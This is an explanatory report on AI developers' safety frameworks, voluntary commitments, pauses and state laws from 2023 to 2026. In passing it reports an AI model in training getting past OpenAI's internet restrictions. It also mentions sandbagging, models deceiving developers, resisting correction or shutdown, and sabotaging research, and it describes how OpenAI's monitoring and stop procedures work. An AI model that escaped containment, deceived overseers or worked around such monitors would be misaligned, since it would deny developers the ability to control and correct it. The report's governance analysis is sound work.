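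### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments list three outcomes, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes. Companies should manage severe risks, make someone accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. To manage the risks, a company needs a framework with four parts:

1. A capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
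2. A test for that ability. A developer might ask two groups of novices to plan a laboratory procedure, give only one group the model, and compare the results.
3. A safeguard that makes the ability tolerable, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights.
4. A stopping rule for a model that crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

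The Seoul text set a strict stopping rule. Companies committed to keep developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds, and to abandon the model if no safeguard could keep the risk that low. The rule made no exception for companies whose rivals were less careful. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own results, and governments had no power to object.

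### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework classified models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower.

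OpenAI's April 2025 version kept two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This part of the rewrite was mostly a clarification, since a model rated medium with its safeguards on is much the same as a High model with adequate safeguards.

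OpenAI loosened its framework by removing persuasion from it. The company reasoned that persuasion did not fit its new criteria, which favour dangers that are severe, measurable, and sudden or impossible to undo. It planned to deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and media, told *Fortune* that this ignored the danger to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's criteria are sensible for a framework about catastrophes, but they suit persuasion badly, because a slow change in what millions of people believe could be severe without being sudden. Usage rules also apply only after release, and the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold that could hold back a very persuasive model.

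The clause about rivals drew more attention. Under it, OpenAI might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics saw the clause as inviting a race to the bottom. The conditions make it less permissive than that, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them, and the clause loosened a rule that had no such exception.

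Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped its general requirement to safety-test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this change off its own list. The same rewrite added some research subjects, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the undermining of safeguards. It did not set a level at which OpenAI had to act on them.

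In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework again after a breach at the AI company Hugging Face and signs that OpenAI's Astra model was nearing the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). New monitoring increased the computing power needed by about 20 percent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

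The rules that followed were tighter because they covered training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody fully predicted.

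By 18 November, OpenAI's review process had three stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes them as sandboxed research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a review between stages. In the sandbox, OpenAI aims to contain the model. Once staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and at release the company adds protection against misuse by the public. The review before staff use is the most valuable addition, because a model with wide access to a company's systems can do damage long before any customer sees it.

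OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can see things that an evaluator with only a finished model would miss, though OpenAI chose them and can presumably end the pilot.

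### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many other developers' frameworks. It defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. In the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

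Anthropic's promise was never absolute, since the first version allowed it to be loosened in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing recklessly towards catastrophe. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic went further and said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the danger would then be small. OpenAI's much-criticised clause, published six months later, closely resembles this footnote.

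Still, the main text kept the commitment through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The table lists the most important of the smaller changes before and after the February 2026 rewrite. Most of the reasons come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

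| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months, up from three | Loosened | The shorter interval led to rushed testing |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone triggers more study instead of stronger safeguards | Loosened | Early forms of this ability do not need the stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tightened | Progress could outrun its ability to judge risks |
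| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in tidy levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders is likelier |
| April 2026 | Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it | Clarified | Readers had found the wording unclear |
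| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened | None stated |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosened | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

Some of the loosening seems to reflect lessons from experience. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished its tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and a longer interval may well produce better tests. The change of May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic made it about a week before first applying the ASL-3 standard to a model, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic's reasoning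 about insiders may be right, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made the change a year earlier.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, effective from 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to stop. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

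Anthropic's recommendations for developers can go well beyond its own commitments. One threshold covers models that could replace the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should be able to show that even well-funded groups are unlikely to steal it or get around its safeguards. This probably means security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own commitments are to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of misuse and to send policymakers its advice on the worst threats. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop if these measures prove insufficient.

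PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 had abandoned explicit references to pausing. That is slightly too strong for the policy as it now stands, because an appendix in version 3.4 promises delays in two situations:

- Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
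- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Both promises depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI probably helped double the pace of progress. For example, if developers' effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic said in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model would not meet the pace test if AI greatly sped up research but obstacles kept overall progress steady.

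Anthropic presents the April change as a clarification. Both changes rule out readings under which a model would have qualified sooner, so the promises to delay apply later. The requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports uses the same definition.

The new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and must explain why the models' benefits justify their dangers. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, must approve the report. Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined at finding ways around its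 weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal early.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that its competitors might not pause when it did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told *Time* that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks.

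On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A critic can say that the company dropped a rule just as it was about to apply. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a threshold nobody can measure with confidence is a poor basis for halting a company. Both may be true. Measurement problems gave Anthropic a reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they didn't require it to make stopping depend on its competitors. The new stopping rule is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which Anthropic had accepted.

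### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The company expected to pause further development or deployment if a model came close to one of these levels before the safeguards were ready. The second version, of February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability and required a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached certain critical capability levels. It also began to address models that might deceive their developers.

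That version of Google's framework set stricter procedures but committed the company to less. Google described the safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It argued that the measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and Anthropic made nearly the same argument a year later. Google's condition was vaguer than OpenAI's because Google did not promise to announce a change or to stay more protective than its rivals.

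The third version of Google's framework, published in September 2025, mostly tightened it. Google extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and gave more attention to models that might resist being corrected or shut down. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Two well-informed companies thus reached opposite conclusions about the same risk, which suggests that choosing which risks to track is still largely a matter of judgement.

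Meta published its first framework in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta committed for the first time to stop developing any model that reached "critical" risk. It also said it would not release a model that reached "high" risk until it had reduced the risk. However, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If people could already carry out the attack with a rival's model, Meta's model would not count as critical. Meta could therefore adjust to its competitors without changing its policy or telling anyone.

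Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft the same month that applied only to unspecified future models. The final version, in August 2025, was tighter because it set numerical limits for models in use, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test. To guard against loss of control, xAI relied partly on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and accepted any dishonesty rate below 50 percent. Outsiders can check numerical limits, but this one would pass a model that lied in 49 percent of cases, and honesty in a short test is little evidence of whether a model would evade human control. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety policies closely, called the framework "dreadful".

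### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025, the day it announced the second version of its framework, Google also dropped its 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The company had published the list after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

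Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that global competition for AI leadership had grown more complex. They said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch criticised the decision, saying it showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law.

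This was a clear loosening, though someone who believes that democratic armies need good AI may well welcome it. The old pledge had an advantage that safety frameworks lack. It needed no threshold or test of dangerous abilities, so employees could see that a weapons contract broke it, even if they sometimes argued about what counted as a weapon. Due diligence happens inside the company, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was done well.

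### Can one company usefully stop alone?

The most common defence of the looser stopping rules is that a company that stops alone achieves nothing or makes things worse. Anthropic argues, roughly, that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. It adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic repeated the point in June 2026, saying that a pause by a single lab would mainly change who leads, according to Quartz (2026).

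Whether a developer that pauses alone loses its lead depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both are heading towards the same dangerous capability. If the leader stops for six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks later and the leader still gets there first. If it stops for a year, the rival gets there first, three months after the leader would have. A solo pause can therefore delay the capability by no more than the length of the lead, unless the rival changes its speed in response. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so he is probably right that a long pause by one company would mostly hand over the lead.

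Anthropic accepts this logic in its policy, where it promises to delay while it has a significant lead. But the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Anthropic will rarely have such evidence in so close a race. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition is met.

Giving up the lead matters only if the company that takes it is less careful. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley illustrated this with rough numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, Anthropic should not stop alone, because that would double the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. But staff at every leading developer can make the same argument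 about their own company, which gives them all a reason to continue even though at most one of them can be right. The example also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic makes its rivals race harder by racing itself.

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask other companies for them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens, but thinks that staying in front also spurs others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate". The race to the top also complicates the argument against one company pausing alone. If competitors copy what Anthropic does, they might have copied a firm promise to pause, as OpenAI and Google copied the idea of having a framework. By the same logic, they can copy a weaker promise,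 as GovAI fears.

The argument is weakest when the danger comes from a company's own model. If Anthropic builds the most capable model in the world and cannot protect it from theft, whoever steals it gains an ability that rivals might have needed months to develop. A model that sabotages research inside the company is another such danger. The leading developer can prevent these harms by stopping, at least for a while, even if everyone else continues, because its competitors have not yet created the same risk.

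In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the decision, and Anthropic's published policy did not clearly require it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI had also paused some of its own training that autumn.

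Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but the delay seems to have done Anthropic little immediate commercial harm. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence, since any commercial damage would appear later, when a rival released a better model. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't determine without access to the company's schedule. Still, the delay shows that a leading developer thought a short unilateral pause was worthwhile, which is hard to explain if unilateral pauses are always useless.

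The case against one developer pausing alone for long is still fairly strong, and it leads naturally to calls for common rules. Anthropic has said that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check on one another. It warned that cheating would be tempting because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass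 the first check.

Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Until developers or governments agree on rules on pace, each company's rule for when to stop will depend partly on its own estimate of what its competitors are doing.

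## Whether developers kept their promises

Several groups have compared developers' safety promises with what the developers later did. Their results differ widely, partly because they count different things. How developers handled the few promises that became difficult to keep is probably more informative than the averages.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks and publish reports on what their models could do. President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order did not affect these promises.

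In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

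The study's scorers gave points only for published evidence, but just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its word. A company with excellent security would have scored zero on security if it had published nothing about it.

Other scoring choices made companies look better. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind. Without the four questions on marking, the average score would fall to about 47 percent. The scorers also credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from detection. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research,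 although it dissolved its best-known alignment team in 2024.

It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had reason to do so anyway because it advertises the models. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed that September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

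### The Seoul deadline

The promise that companies made in Seoul was easier to check, because it required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft, so both would have fared better in a tracker that checked only whether a document existed.

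Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the contents of the 12 frameworks that companies had published since Seoul against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The grades measure how much the companies had promised, so a company can score badly even if it does everything its framework requires.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the newest broad assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and what the Index records about the Seoul promise.

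| Company | Overall score | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Kept |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Kept |
| Meta | 1.32 | Kept |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Signed, nothing published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Never signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | Kept, after the deadline |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Never signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Signed, nothing published |

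xAI eventually published its framework and still scored below Z.ai, which had broken the promise, and Alibaba, which had never made it. That is not a mistake. The experts graded companies against an absolute standard of safety, and they thought xAI's thresholds had no real effect on its decisions. But it means that the Index is a poor guide to who keeps promises. Anthropic came first even though one reviewer thought its retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

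The Index's grades also depend a good deal on its design. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute then gave the six areas equal weight, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. Two of the ten indicators for sharing information are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had backed. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey, and the institute could not verify their answers.

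### Promises that became expensive

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to a fifth.

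OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was less precise than it sounded. It covered only the computing power the company had at the time. If a company owns 1,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and 10,000 three years later, a fifth of the original stock is only 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI could also say that most of the computing power would come later, since the pledge ran for four years. Outsiders had no records to check, so they learned of the problem only when employees left the company.

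Promises to publish safety reports had a similar weakness, because they set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, though the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

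Whether OpenAI broke a promise with GPT-4.1 depends on which version of the White House commitments one applies. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the existing frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, so that version would cover it. The September 2023 version would not, because it covered only models more powerful than the company's own best one, and by April 2025 OpenAI had stronger models than GPT-4.1.

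Testing periods shrank too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, whereas some had been given six months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but one tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. No commitment set a minimum length, so a company could keep a promise to allow outside testing by giving testers a single afternoon. The timing of a test can matter as much as its length, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

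### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic kept a promise that brought it into conflict with the Defense Department. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, it asked for assurances that the department would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department formally did so in early March.

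The designation restricted the military's own use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflicted:

- On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the department's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
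- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic therefore lost the contract, and it lost the argument in the appeals court, but it kept its two limits. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes keep a promise even when it loses business by doing so, but weaker evidence that the promise protects anyone. When journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. The Future of Life Institute adds that he thought the use did not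 cross Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision. Amodei could well be right, but a company that can't see how a customer uses its model has to rely on what the customer tells it.

The two limits were also narrower than the company's earlier position. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their earlier bans on military uses.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

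In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human help, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

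No promise obliged Anthropic to restrict the model's release, and the company said its scaling policy had not required it. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of the best model in the world, time its competitors could have used to catch up. A sceptic could argue that it gave up less than it seems, since the chosen organisations included valuable customers and the news was superb publicity.

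### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed from a written rule in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI applied the rule fairly strictly, since it did not formally rate Astra Critical until September and could have waited for firmer evidence.

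The other cause was the July breach at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI models, though not Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra.

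OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run where a model used tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to stop the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

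These measures did not stop a model in training from getting past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It would resume only once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others.

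OpenAI dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the halt to its other work seems to have begun around 25 September and lasted about a week. In October the company said it would end internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November OpenAI could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

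Both pauses were real and probably expensive, but OpenAI decided when they began and when the danger had passed. Its framework also lets its leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group. Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that had made the pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders could not test that claim either.

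### Why some promises held

Precise wording seems to have helped developers keep their promises. Anthropic had named two uses it would not allow, and OpenAI had written down what a Critical rating required, so any retreat would have been obvious to employees and journalists. When a promise is vaguer, a company that publishes a report three weeks late, or gives testers only a few days, can usually find an interpretation under which it kept its word.

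Setting a deadline also helped. Meta published its first framework and xAI its first draft in the weeks before the Seoul deadline, while OpenAI's pledge of computing power ran over four years, which let the shortfall go unnoticed. But Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline by more than a year without any penalty, so deadlines mostly work on companies that mind criticism.

Outside checks were the weakest part of nearly every promise. The trackers could confirm that a document existed, but they could not measure how OpenAI allocated its computing power, inspect its repairs in September or observe how Claude was used in a military operation.

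The cost of keeping a promise is a bad predictor of whether a company keeps it. Google was late with a document that cost it almost nothing, while Anthropic gave up a large contract to keep a promise. It may matter more whether breaking the promise would hurt the company itself. OpenAI had good reason to fear another breach by its own models, and Anthropic's reputation with staff and customers depends on its limits. This is only a guess, because there are so few cases and any promises that companies quietly kept or broke are missing from the record.

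A precise promise also has a drawback, since a company that can rewrite it at any time rarely needs to break it. The clearest promises were the pledges to stop if safeguards were not ready, and the four leading American developers weakened those pledges before they had to stop for long.

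## State frontier AI laws and the federal attempts to override them, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 California and New York turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into law. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, on 29 September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. Over the same months, President Trump and his allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI.

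### What SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener based the new bill, SB 53, on the advice of Newsom's working group. Bommasani and colleagues had summed up that advice as "trust but verify". SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow safety rules that they write themselves.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a new company that trained such a model but had sold little would be exempt from those duties.

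A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

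SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking a safety promise can now lead to a fine as well as bad publicity. But the developer can still rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

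Developers must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. A delay like Google's in publishing safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule for any model above the threshold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

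SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can rely on an older state law if they report a violation. That law may not help an engineer who warns about something dangerous but legal, and much that is dangerous remains legal under SB 53. Winshell (2025) traced the narrow coverage to late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

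Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" group.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Recovered |
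| Safety plan | Protocol, with a redacted copy for the public | Public framework that the developer must follow | Recovered |
| Risk assessment | Before release, with records that let others repeat the tests | Public summary with each release | Partly recovered |
| Internal use | No quarterly summaries | Summary to the state, normally every three months | New |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Within 15 days, mostly for deaths, injuries or catastrophes | Partly recovered |
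| Whistleblowers | Employees in general | Mainly staff who handle safety risks | Partly recovered |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Given up |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No such duty | Given up |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban | Given up |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million, with no need for harm | Smaller, but easier to impose |

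SB 53 restored most of the public disclosure that SB 1047 would have required, but almost none of its other obligations on developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in one analysis. An earlier draft included yearly outside audits, according to another committee analysis, but the final law omits them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

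### How New York's RAISE Act shrank

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she proposed replacing the whole text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislative leaders won some concessions in the negotiations. Hochul signed the original bill on condition that they amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

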